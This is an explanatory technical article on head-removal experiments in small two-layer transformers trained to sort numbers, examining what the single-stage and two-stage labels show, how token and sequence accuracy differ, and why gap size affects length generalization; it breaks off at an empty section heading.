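# Testing by head removal whether a transformer solves a task in one stage or two

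## Removing a head and reading the accuracy that remains

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or numbers) and predicts the next one. It consists of a stack of layers, each containing one or more attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another. In a head removal experiment, a researcher switches off one attention head in a trained transformer, leaves all the learned weights unchanged, and measures how often the model still gives the right answer. Head removal is a form of ablation, which means replacing the output of some component in a trained model, without retraining, to see what the model can do without it.

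In a very small model, head removal can also be used to classify how the model solves a task. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers on tasks that one attention layer could manage, such as sorting a list of numbers, and then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models still sorted as accurately as before, while others got almost every list wrong. They call a model's solution single-stage if it keeps its accuracy after the removal and two-stage if it does not. Assigning these labels takes only one number per model, but it is less clear how much can be inferred from them about the computation inside, which depends first on what the removal changes.

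### The parts of a two-layer transformer

Each token enters the model as an embedding, e, which is a vector (a list of numbers) from a learned table. At every position in the sequence, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream. It starts as e, and each later component adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

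An attention head moves information between positions. For each position t it computes a query vector from the residual stream at t, and for each position s a key vector and a value vector from the stream at s. The fit between query and key fixes how much weight position s gets:

weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (query at t · key at s) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a model that produces its output from left to right, s runs only over t and the positions before it. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by the output projection matrix, and adds the result to the stream at t. In a sorting model, for instance, the head at the position of a 5 may put nearly all its weight on the position of a 7, and the stream at the 5 then contains information about the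 7.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. It can rework what the stream already contains at that position, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. A layer is an attention module, with one head or several side by side, followed by an MLP. The MLP receives the stream after the attention module of the same layer has added its output, as the equations in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) show.

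With two layers and one head in each, which is the architecture of Gatmiry and colleagues' main experiments, every position ends up with five vectors:

- e, the embedding
- a₁ = Attention₁(e), from the first head
- m₁ = MLP₁(e + a₁), from the first MLP
- a₂ = Attention₂(e + a₁ + m₁), from the second head
- m₂ = MLP₂(e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂), from the second MLP

(The two attention formulas are shorthand, since a head also takes in the streams at earlier positions.) The final vector is their sum,

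e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

and a last matrix, the readout, turns this sum into a score for every possible next token. The token with the highest score is the model's prediction.

### The test, step by step

1. Train the two-layer model until it solves the task almost without error, and set aside any model that never gets there.
2. Set a₂ to zero at every position, with all weights as training left them.
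3. Leave everything else running, the second MLP included.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on fresh inputs.
5. Compare the result with a threshold. At or above it the model counts as single-stage, below it as two-stage.

Gatmiry and colleagues draw new random lists at every training step, from a space so large that a repeat is very unlikely, so any new batch will do for the test. They call the result of step 4 "removability" when they score whole output sequences. For step 5, in a follow-up with deeper models, they treat attention layers as removable if sequence accuracy stays at or above 0.999.

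Suppose the model receives the same tokens before and after the removal. Then e, a₁ and m₁ come out exactly as they did, because the model computes them before it reaches the second head. The second MLP is the one remaining component whose input changes. It now works on e + a₁ + m₁, and its output is some other vector, m₂′. The readout therefore receives

e + a₁ + m₁ + m₂′

and a loss of accuracy can come about in two ways. The readout may have needed a₂ itself, or it may have needed the m₂ that the second MLP could compute only with a₂ in its input. Removal lumps the two together. There is also a smaller side effect. Each component, and the readout too, in fact receives a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, and taking one term out of a sum changes the factor by which the model rescales the others. Formulas like the ones above leave normalization out for simplicity,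 as Barez and colleagues do, but the running model does not.

Removing a₂ tests whether the model needs a second stage. Without a₂, a position can receive information from other positions only through the first head, which delivers a single weighted average of vectors computed from bare embeddings. In the intact model, the second head can also collect vectors from other positions that already contain the first head's results. If a model sorts perfectly with a₂ set to zero, it can sort with one round of collecting information from other positions.

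After the removal, the model still has one attention head and two MLPs, which is more than a one-layer transformer has. The second MLP may matter. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that in the single-stage sorting models, the first head gathers a few candidates for the next number, and both MLPs and the readout then select the right one. "Single-stage" therefore describes the attention and leaves open how much the second MLP contributes.

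Step 2 is easy to get wrong in layers with several heads. The output projection mixes the heads' results, so zeroing part of the attention module's output after the projection removes a bit of every head. The correct method is to zero a head's result before the projection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods on a controlled copying task. The effects they measured were almost uncorrelated across heads (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. Layers with one head avoid this problem because the module's whole output comes from that head. Gatmiry and colleagues zero each head before the projection in their models with several heads.

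### Two ways of counting correct answers

"Accuracy" in step 4 can mean two things. Token accuracy is the share of output positions where the model predicts the right token, given the correct preceding tokens. Sequence accuracy is the share of outputs in which every token is right.

Suppose a model has to sort 7, 2, 9, 5 into 2, 5, 7, 9. It correctly predicts 2 and then 5, but next predicts 9 instead of 7. For the last step it receives the correct 7, whatever it predicted before, and correctly predicts 9. Three of the four predictions are right, so token accuracy on this list is 75 percent, but the output as a whole counts as a failure. A model that made exactly one such error on every four-number list would have a token accuracy of 75 percent and a sequence accuracy of zero. Any threshold between those figures would give the model opposite labels depending on which accuracy was used.

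### Where the method comes from

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested how many heads a working language system needs. They multiplied the output of each head h by a mask ξₕ, equal to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it, so that the attention module's output became the sum of ξₕ · Attₕ over all heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit them with introducing the technique. One of the two models that Michel and colleagues tested translated English into French and had 96 heads in the self-attention layers of its encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. When they removed these heads one at a time, only 8 of the removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. Most layers of the translation model and of BERT, a language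 model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, needed only a single head. But keeping only the best head in the last layer that links the encoder to the French output lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from about 36. When they removed heads from all over the network together, they could remove about 20 percent in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT before performance fell sharply. Voita and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year with masks that the model learns by gradient descent.

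Michel and colleagues call a dispensable head "redundant given the rest of the model". That qualification also applies in the two-layer case, where it is easy to overlook.

### What the task allows and what the model does

To test whether a one-layer transformer can learn a task, researchers can train one-layer transformers on it. For sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues point to Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who did this in 2021 and reached an accuracy close to 1 on the lengths they trained on. Removing heads can help determine whether a particular two-layer model uses its second attention layer. The answer can differ between two models with the same architecture and training data, even if they differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights.

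The two questions are not wholly independent, but the inference runs in one direction only. If a two-layer model keeps its full accuracy with a₂ at zero, then its own weights prove that one attention head and two MLPs can do the task. If the model collapses, nothing follows about what one layer could have learned. Training may simply have led this model to spread the work over both heads, and the remaining parts then fail for want of a component around which their weights took shape. A one-layer model trained from scratch never had that component to lean on. (A one-layer model that fails to learn is weak evidence too, since the fault may lie with the optimizer or with the size of the vectors.)

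### What the labels take for granted

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about the insides of neural networks, argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions on which such claims rest. To read the accuracy after removal as a count of stages, one has to make six:

1. The intact model solves the task. Gatmiry and colleagues exclude seeds that never learned it when they count solution types, because a failure after removal means little in a model that failed before.
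2. One layer could suffice. Where it could not, every successful model needs its second attention layer and the label carries no information. Sorting lists with repeated numbers is such a case, according to Gatmiry and colleagues, for a model that receives no signal of where each token stands.
3. The replacement value is harmless. There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a head, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. The second MLP may break down because its input has become unlike anything in training, and a model that had no real need of its second head would then pass for two-stage. The head's average output is one common alternative to zero.
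4. Nothing else takes over. Kadem and Zheng mention that later components can compensate for a missing head. Accuracy then survives although the intact model did use the head, and the error goes the other way, towards "single-stage".
5. Needing both heads means using them in sequence. Yet a₁ and a₂ are terms of one sum, and the readout may need both even if the second head takes nothing from the first. Removal is just as damaging in that case as in a true two-step computation.
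6. The metric and the threshold do not decide the label. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) counts the choice of metric among the decisions that affect the outcome of an ablation and that researchers often leave implicit.

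## Sorting numbers with a two-layer transformer

One attention layer is enough to sort numbers, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's result suggested. In 2023, several people trained very small one-layer models and worked out the sorting algorithm from the models' weights.

### One head is enough

Qi and Zhong, working at a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, trained a transformer with one layer, one head and no MLP to sort ten different integers between 0 and 14. Such lists have only 3,003 possible sorted versions, and the model got every one of them right. Suppose it has just output the number t. The next number then comes about as follows:

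1. The head puts its weight on input numbers larger than t and very little on the rest.
2. Among the larger numbers, it gives more weight to the smaller ones.
3. Every number that receives weight raises its own score as the next output, so the smallest number above t wins.

When the input is 7, 2, 9, 5 and the model has already output 2 and 5, only 7 and 9 pass the filter. The head gives 7 more attention than 9, so the model outputs 7. The algorithm fails when numbers repeat, because the correct number after a 5 may be another 5, which the filter excludes. When Qi and Zhong allowed repeats, the same kind of model still sorted 98.6 percent of random lists, but it also had information about positions.

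In the same month, Bagiński and Kolly's *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023) also reported this attention pattern, which was clearest in models with a single head.

McDougall (2023), in *Mech Interp Challenge October*, set readers the puzzle of explaining a sorting model with one layer, two heads and again no MLP. *Mech Interp Challenge November* gave the solution a month later. When three numbers x < y < z are close together, the head at x often gives more weight to z than to y, but the model still correctly outputs y. This happens because attending to a number adds a vector to the residual stream that raises that number's score, slightly raises the scores of those just below it, and lowers the scores of those just above. Weight on z therefore raises y's score, while weight on y lowers z's, so y can end up with the higher score despite getting less weight.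 The attention weights alone are therefore not enough to predict which number the model will output.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) used McDougall's set-up, with lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, and also trained a one-head version. The one-head version reached full accuracy after about 100 training steps, as they had reported earlier in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*.

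Some kinds of sorting do need a second layer. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained transformers to sort items by shape, then by colour within each shape, then by texture. Their one-layer models could place the items that always come first or last but failed on those in between. Two-layer models with one head per layer predicted nearly every token correctly. The first-layer head spread its attention over items with the same shape as the current one, and the second-layer head picked out the next item.

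### Training and removal

In Gatmiry and colleagues' main experiment, each input consists of K different integers, picked at random from 1 to N, followed by a separator token. The model must then output the same integers in ascending order. It predicts the smallest integer at the separator, and it predicts the next larger one at each number in the sorted list. K is 16 in most of their runs, and N is 256 in the main one.

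The two-layer model has no positional encodings, so a token's embedding contains no information about its position. Gatmiry and colleagues omitted them because they wanted to test lists longer than those in training, and a model that relies on absolute positions cannot handle positions beyond those it saw in training. In preliminary runs, positional encodings also led to algorithms that were harder to interpret, in which each token attended to itself and the model depended on this self-attention.

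They trained each model for 60,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. Each step used 4,096 lists, for a total of about 246 million, out of some 10²⁵ possible sets of 16 numbers. Accuracy reached 100 percent early on, and the training error fell close to zero over the remaining steps. The lists came in the same order for every model, and only the initial weights differed.

All the models sorted perfectly at this point. Without the second attention layer, sequence accuracy stayed where it was in one group and dropped to about 0 in the other, with practically nothing in between. As long as one counts whole lists, it therefore hardly matters where the threshold between single-stage and two-stage lies. (Single tokens survive better. Many two-stage models still predict the next number correctly if it is exactly one larger than the current one.)

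When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the first attention layer instead, every model's score fell to 0. So no model had learned to sort with its second head without relying on the first. But this removal is also the more disruptive of the two, because the first MLP, the second head and the second MLP all use the first head's output and receive unfamiliar input without it.

### How a single-stage model sorts

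As in the one-layer models, the first head of a single-stage model puts most of its weight on the next larger number and smaller amounts on numbers further up. Gatmiry and colleagues counted how many numbers received a weight above 0.04. At the training length, the count was about 3.6 per position, compared with about 1.5 for either head of a two-stage model.

The residual stream thus receives a blend of several candidates. Sometimes the wrong one has the largest weight and the model still predicts the right number, as McDougall's model did, so something after the attention weights must be narrowing the candidates down. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect the MLPs and the readout. But McDougall's model had no MLP, and the vectors that its heads added to the stream made the correction, so at least part of the narrowing may happen inside the first head.

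The intact models also provide some evidence for the single-stage label. In models with that label, the second head almost never attends to the number the model predicts. If this head normally supplied the answer, and other components took over only after its removal, it would probably attend to that number often.

The second head of a single-stage model could still have a lesser role. Urdshals and Urdshals found an example in a one-layer model with two heads, trained on lists of closely spaced numbers. One head did the sorting, and the other lowered the scores of the numbers that the first one raised. When they replaced the second head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly. The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it also reflects how confident the model is in the right answer. The head had been making correct predictions slightly more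 certain. Removing the second head of a single-stage model and measuring only accuracy would not reveal a similar effect.

### Lists longer than those in training

Gatmiry and colleagues tested their models on every list length from 2 up to N, the length at which a list contains every number in the vocabulary. Two-stage models stayed almost perfect on lists far longer than the 16-number lists they had trained on, while single-stage models lost accuracy. The label therefore predicts a difference that accuracy at the training length could not show, because both kinds of model score 100 percent there.

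Sorting transformers often fail on lists longer than those in their training data. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained such models in the standard way on lists of up to 20 numbers and measured accuracy below 1 percent on lists of 100. Accuracy improved when they trained the model simultaneously on a helper task, such as finding the next larger element. Gatmiry and colleagues got almost perfect results from some seeds without a helper task.

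They found that the single-stage solution, which uses less of the network, does worse on new kinds of input, contrary to the common expectation that simple solutions generalize better. However, single-stage models do generalize better when the task is to find the minimum of a list, and in sorting the failure occurs only in models with one head per layer. Models with one layer and one head, which Gatmiry and colleagues also trained on 16 numbers, fail on long lists as well. That fits the idea that a single-stage model is in effect a one-layer sorter with an idle attention layer on top.

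### Narrow gaps

Gatmiry and colleagues trace the difference to the gap, the distance between a number and the next larger one in the list. The more numbers one draws from a fixed range, the closer together they lie. For K numbers from 1 to N,

mean gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

probability that a gap equals 1 = K / N

The second formula takes a few steps. A particular pair of neighbours, such as 41 and 42, is in the list with probability K(K − 1) / (N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 such pairs, so the average list contains K(K − 1) / N of them. A list has K − 1 gaps in all, and dividing by that number leaves K / N. For a vocabulary of 256 the values are:

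| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Gaps of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 18% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 33% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 58% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 88% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Single gaps of 1 are common in training, since a list of 16 numbers contains nearly one on average. Long runs of them are very rare. A list of 16 consecutive integers has a probability of about 2 in 10²³, so the 246 million training lists almost certainly didn't include one.

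Gatmiry and colleagues gave both kinds of model consecutive integers in scrambled order. The two-stage models sorted them, while the single-stage models could not, even when the list was short. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation. With a fixed vocabulary, the numbers in a longer list are closer together on average, so tests on long lists cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of crowding. The short consecutive lists show that crowding is enough to cause the failure. It is less clear whether length alone would cause problems. Gatmiry and colleagues mention that Yan and colleagues had observed in 2020 that sorting transformers have trouble with numerically close inputs and that their attention loses sharpness beyond the training length, but had not connected the two problems.

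A finer version of the test used random lists containing a run of consecutive integers and scored only the predictions inside the run. Two-stage models that had trained on lists of 12 or more numbers made no errors, however long the run. When the whole list was consecutive, single-stage models that had trained on 32 numbers got 89 percent of the predictions right, which means three or four errors in the 31 predictions for each list. Single-stage models that had trained on 64 numbers, where every fourth gap is a 1, made no errors. One stage can evidently handle narrow gaps if they are frequent enough in training.

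Why should a head adapt to the gaps it trains on? Urdshals and Urdshals have a partial answer from their one-layer models. Assume that a head's attention score falls by a fixed amount c for each unit by which a number exceeds the current one. Take two candidates that lie a distance δ apart. Their scores differ by c · δ, and because softmax works with exponentials, the nearer candidate receives

e^(c · δ)

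times the weight of the farther one. If c is 0.2, say, then for two candidates 15 apart the ratio is about 20 to 1, and for two consecutive integers it is 1.2 to 1. A steeper slope would separate consecutive integers too, but once the typical list comes out right there is little training error left to make the slope steeper.

This predicts that the slope is inversely proportional to the mean gap in training. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the mean gap over an order of magnitude in models with two heads, and the product of gap and slope, scaled by the overall size of the attention scores, stayed nearly constant. They acknowledge that the argument rests on rough approximations, and they did not change the slope of a trained model to see whether the gaps it handles best would shift.

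The candidate counts in Gatmiry and colleagues' models support the same conclusion. At eight times the training length, the first head spread its weight over 8.7 candidates per position in a single-stage model, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage model. They argue that the two heads in two-stage models divide the work by gap size, so the first can concentrate on the narrow gaps.

Models also do worse on lists with unusually wide gaps. In McDougall's puzzle, the lists the model got wrong had large jumps, while the average gap by the formula above is only 52 / 11, or 4.7. Qi and Zhong's model never failed on distinct numbers, but its loss was highest on a list made up of 0 and the numbers from 6 to 14, which contains the widest gap possible in their task. Gatmiry and colleagues put one wide gap in each list and found that every model works up to a certain width and then fails abruptly. Models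 trained on longer lists fail at narrower gaps. Two-stage models usually handle wider gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length, so they have an advantage at both ends of the range.

The training length also limits what one can infer from the label. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 seeds at each of several lengths between 4 and 64, with N at 256. Every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorted lists of up to 256 essentially without error. None of those trained on shorter lists did so perfectly, and they differed widely despite having the same label. At a training length of 4, token accuracy on lists of 256 correlated at 0.77 with the share of the first head's attention that went to the input list where the gap was 1. Removing the second head does not measure what the first head does at narrow gaps, which one has to know to predict how such a model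 will do on long lists.

### What tips a model towards one solution

Before training, the weights are random numbers with a certain standard deviation, the initialization scale. Small changes in it can settle which solution a model learns. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 seeds in each of several conditions, on lists of 16 numbers from a vocabulary of 128:

| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage models |
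|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

They suggest that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients and so learns earlier. If the first layer has this advantage, it may solve the task before the second layer contributes, leaving little error for the second head to learn from. This would explain why the second head of a single-stage model so rarely attends to the number the model predicts. They did not track the two layers during training to check this order, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

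Steering also strengthens the evidence for a link between the label and performance on long lists. The link seen among seeds at equal scales mostly held when seeds were pushed into the other solution, so it is less likely to be a coincidence. Steered two-stage models generally sort long lists, and steered single-stage models generally do not. With the second layer at 0.013, however, a few models generalized less well than other two-stage models. Gatmiry and colleagues examined the worst of them and found signs that it relied more on its second layer than on its first, and that the layers did not divide the work by gap size as usual. The removal test had labelled it two-stage, like all the others.

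Changing the scale of both layers together has a less orderly effect. At very small scales about half the seeds become two-stage, and at very large scales nearly all become single-stage. In between, some values favour one solution and some the other. (The caption to the same results describes nearly all seeds outside a narrow band as single-stage, which is hard to square with an even split at the small end.)

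Two-stage solutions are also more common with larger vocabularies. With 16 numbers per list, nearly all seeds were single-stage at a vocabulary size of N = 64, and most were two-stage at N = 512. Longer embeddings had the opposite effect. At N = 256, every seed was two-stage with embeddings of length 32 and none was with embeddings of length 80; the majority switched between lengths 60 and 62. Gatmiry and colleagues interpret both results to mean that a model uses its second layer when the task is hard for its capacity. In a large vocabulary, consecutive numbers have more similar embeddings, which makes them harder for one head to tell apart, and longer embeddings leave more room to keep them distinct.

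This reading is straightforward for embedding length, because changing it leaves the lists the same. But a larger vocabulary both adds tokens to distinguish and spreads the numbers out. With 16 numbers, the mean gap is 3.8 at N = 64 and 30 at N = 512, so the training lists for the larger vocabulary contain far fewer narrow gaps. The vocabulary runs cannot show whether the extra tokens or the wider gaps matter. Varying the training length at a fixed vocabulary changes the gaps but not the number of tokens, and the share of two-stage models then rises and falls with no steady trend.

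### Whether the label changes with more training

A label from one checkpoint is of little use if the model switches to the other solution soon afterwards. Gatmiry and colleagues had labeled the models with different embedding lengths at 60,000 steps, when the learning rate was still some way above the final value it would reach at 100,000 steps. They therefore repeated the removal test at 100,000 steps.

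None of the 775 models switched between single-stage and two-stage, but 16 stopped solving the task, 14 of them at the shortest embedding length, 32. Gatmiry and colleagues count only models that can sort, which excludes these 16. The exclusion changed the share of two-stage models at each length by at most one percentage point. To compare the lengths fairly, they had used 70 seeds that learned the task at each length.

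The comparison covers the last part of training, long after accuracy reached 100 percent, so it doesn't show how early training determines which of the two solutions the model learns. Gatmiry and colleagues list as an open question whether one could reliably predict the solution near the start of training.

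## Token accuracy and sequence accuracy on the same sorting models

Gatmiry and colleagues counted the two-stage models among 40 trained sorting models in two ways, and found 15 using sequence accuracy and 17 using token accuracy. The models cover lists of 16 and 32 numbers, vocabularies of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, and five seeds for each combination. In one appendix, they count a model as two-stage if removing its second attention layer reduces sequence accuracy to near zero. In another, they count it as two-stage if the removal reduces token accuracy to below 90 percent.

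Neither appendix discusses the difference. Both describe the same grid and name the same two models as exceptions to a pattern, so the 40 models are probably the same. If so, at least two of them are two-stage by the token rule only. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The first appendix uses 5,000 random lists per model and the second only 500, but even 500 lists contain at least 8,000 predictions, enough to measure token accuracy to within a point or two. Sampling error could change the result only for a model already close to 90 percent.

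### How far apart the two figures can be

A list of K numbers requires K predictions, one for each number in the output. Let S be the sequence accuracy and p the token accuracy over the same set of lists. A list without errors contributes 1 to both averages. A list with at least one error contributes 0 to S, while its contribution to p lies between 0, if every prediction is wrong, and (K − 1)/K, if only one is. So p is at least S and at most S + (1 − S)(K − 1)/K, which simplifies to

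S ≤ p ≤ 1 − (1 − S)/K

When sequence accuracy is zero, token accuracy can still be as high as 0.9375 for lists of 16 numbers and about 0.969 for lists of 32. The two accuracies are identical in a task with a single output token, such as finding a minimum.

The two rules can therefore differ in both directions. A model with exactly one error in every 16-number list is two-stage by the sequence rule and single-stage by the token rule. A model that sorts half of the lists perfectly and gets three quarters of the predictions right in the other half has S = 0.5 and p = 0.875, so it is single-stage by the sequence rule and two-stage by the token rule. The two extra models in the count of 17 must resemble this second model, with sequence accuracy clearly above zero but below 0.9. If the grid also contains models like the first, it must contain correspondingly more like the second.

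The inequality also makes a high value of S more informative than a low one. If sequence accuracy after the removal is still at least 0.999, the threshold that Gatmiry and colleagues use for deeper models, then token accuracy is at least 0.999 too, and at most one list in a thousand contains any error. The model can then do the whole task without its second head, at least on lists like those in the test. A sequence accuracy of zero proves that the removal damaged something, but the damage could be anything from one wrong prediction per list to every prediction being wrong.

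### Errors that come in groups

People often relate the two accuracies by assuming that each prediction is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others, which gives S = p^K. For 16-number lists, the table compares this value with the lowest and highest values the inequality allows. It also includes the value under independence for 32-number lists.

| Token accuracy | Lowest S, K = 16 | Independent errors, K = 16 | Highest S, K = 16 | Independent errors, K = 32 |
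|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.70 | 0.00001 |

If errors at each position are independent, a token accuracy of 0.9, the cut-off used in the count of 17, gives a sequence accuracy of 0.19 for 16-number lists, which is low but not near zero. A moderately damaged model would pass one rule and fail the other without having any unusual pattern of errors.

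Token accuracy and sequence accuracy can change by very different amounts. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of how language models represent sums, reports both for a method that corrects digits as the model produces them. Between the method's strictest setting and its best one, the share of correct digits rose 2.4 points, from 87.3 to 89.7 percent, while the share of fully correct answers rose 9.8 points, from 23.2 to 33.0 percent.

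Sorting errors are not independent, so S can be lower or higher than p^K. It is lower when the same positions are hard in every list. For example, if 14 of the 16 predictions in every list are always right and the other two are each right with probability 0.2, token accuracy is 0.9 but S is only 0.04. S is higher than p^K when the errors are concentrated in some of the lists. If the model never errs on half of the lists and gets each prediction right with probability 0.8 on the other half, token accuracy is again 0.9, but S is 0.51.

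We can expect recurring errors in these models because, without positional encodings or a second head, their predictions depend only on which numbers are in the list, not on their order. In the extreme case, a list contains all 256 numbers in the vocabulary. Every such list contains the same numbers, so the model makes the same predictions each time. Its sequence accuracy must therefore be exactly 0 or 1, and a single wrong prediction makes it 0 while token accuracy is 255/256.

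Large language models also make errors that depend on each other. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists and adding long numbers. They report that the independent-error formula, accuracy = (1 − r)^length, where r is the error rate per token, does not fit their data well. They attribute this to the attention weights staying fixed while the model writes its answer, so a wrong key computed for an early token can keep causing errors until the answer is complete. They therefore base their own formula on the probability that the largest error anywhere in the output stays below a threshold. This formula has two adjustable parameters and predicts accuracy close to 1 on short tasks, followed by a decline that follows a power of the length.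 For very long tasks, this decline is slower than an exponential one. The formula fitted most of their data but failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because that model changes its method depending on the length of the numbers.

Raju and Netrapalli worked with intact models that write out intermediate steps, so we can learn little from their fitted curves about a small sorting model with a head missing. Their argument about keys also applies here. The key of each input number is the same for every output position, so a number whose key attracts too much attention can displace the right answer after each of several smaller numbers.

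Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose splitting the tokens into two groups. If k of the n output tokens are hard, with error rate e₁, and the others are easy, with a much lower rate e₂, then

S ≈ (1 − e₁)^k · (1 − e₂)^(n − k)

The formula still multiplies probabilities, but only k of them matter much. In natural text, the paper counts tokens as hard if they depend on distant context, and it estimates that roughly 5 to 10 percent do. The evidence comes from other studies, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in the formula on one benchmark. Sorting models without their second head are a cleaner example of the same idea, because in them the size of the gap largely separates easy predictions from hard ones.

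### Correct prefixes and the model's own output

Token accuracy also depends on which preceding tokens the model receives. Under the definition used so far, it receives the correct ones at every step. The alternative is greedy generation, in which the model writes the whole list itself and each prediction becomes the next input.

Sequence accuracy is the same whether the model predicts each number from a correct prefix or from its own earlier outputs. If it predicts every number correctly from correct prefixes, its own first output is correct, so the prefix for the second is also correct, and so on to the end. Conversely, if it writes a perfect list by itself, every prefix was correct and it predicted the right number after each.

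Token accuracy can differ a great deal depending on whether the model is given correct prefixes or writes the list itself. Suppose a model sorting 16 numbers gets the first three right, skips the fourth, and makes no other mistake. With correct prefixes, 15 of its 16 predictions are right, or 94 percent. If it writes the list itself, it continues from the fifth number, so every later number appears one place too early. Only three of the 16 outputs are then in the right position, or 19 percent. Token accuracy can also be higher when the model writes the list itself. Suppose the list contains 5, 7 and 9 but no 8, and the model fails after both 5 and 7. With correct prefixes, it makes two errors. If it writes the list itself and puts an 8 after the 5, it never has to continue from 7. It may then go on correctly with 9, so only one number is wrong.

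For the removal test, correct prefixes are the better choice if the aim is to find out which predictions need the second head, because earlier mistakes can't affect later predictions. Greedy generation is closer to how people use a model, but its token accuracy doesn't separate the original mistake from the later ones it causes.

### Which predictions survive the removal

Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from two-stage models and broke down their token accuracy by the gap to the next number. Where the next number was one larger, most seeds still had an accuracy of 100 percent, though a minority lost accuracy even there. These models have a sequence accuracy of about zero on random lists, so the figure that determines their label leaves out a large part of what they can do.

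Another appendix reports results for different values of the current number, the one after which the model has to continue. At a gap of 1, accuracy without the second attention was close to chance for small current numbers, rose steeply around 150 and approached 1 from about 250 up. At a gap of 10, it rose similarly but levelled off near 0.7. At a gap of 50, it stayed near zero throughout.

The two reports are hard to reconcile. A model that fails after most numbers below 150 cannot have 100 percent accuracy at gap 1 unless the test contains almost no small numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues give neither the vocabulary size nor the number of models for the second measurement, although the values above 250 imply a vocabulary larger than 256. The curves may describe one of the minority seeds, or models trained in a different setting.

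They attribute the survival of narrow gaps to the closeness of the two numbers, but this does not explain why the size of the current number should matter when the gap is always 1. Competition from other larger numbers may play a part. In a list of 32 numbers from 1 to 512, about 28 of the others are larger than 50 but only about 7 are larger than 400, so the first head has many more candidates to suppress after a small number. This is a guess, which one could test by changing the current number while holding the count of larger candidates constant.

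Even a rough accuracy profile is enough to show how partial survival turns into a sequence accuracy of zero. Take lists of 16 numbers from a vocabulary of 256. The smallest number in a list exceeds g if none of the numbers from 1 to g is in it, which has the probability

(N − K)/N · (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) · …, with g factors

The later gaps have the same distribution, so this gives the share of predictions with a gap above g. For the first prediction, the smallest number itself counts as the gap. We assume an accuracy of 1 for gaps up to 5, 0.7 for gaps above 5 and up to 20, and zero for larger gaps. These values roughly follow the measurements at gaps of 1, 10 and 50 for larger current numbers, but the cutoffs at 5 and 20 are arbitrary.

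| Gap | Share of predictions | Assumed accuracy | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 28% | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 6 to 20 | 46% | 0.7 | 0.32 |
| over 20 | 26% | 0 | 0 |

Token accuracy is 0.60. If errors were independent, sequence accuracy would be 0.60¹⁶, or about 3 in 10,000, and a test on 500 lists would almost certainly show zero. Independence is only an approximation, but the average list contains four gaps above 20, each of which is enough to make the sequence wrong, so sequence accuracy cannot be far from zero. Both rules would label this model two-stage, one because sequence accuracy falls to about zero and the other because token accuracy falls by 40 percent.

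With the same profile, the label depends on the lists in the test. Consecutive integers have gaps of only 1, so once the model has the first number, it would sort the rest without its second head and be labelled single-stage. On random lists of 128 numbers from the same vocabulary, where wide gaps are rare, token accuracy would be 0.99 and sequence accuracy about 0.31. Both calculations assume that accuracy at a given gap stays the same in more crowded lists, but it may well fall because the first head has more close values to tell apart. Still, a two-stage label based on random 16-number lists does not establish that the model needs its second head for every kind of list.

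### High token accuracy with few sorted lists

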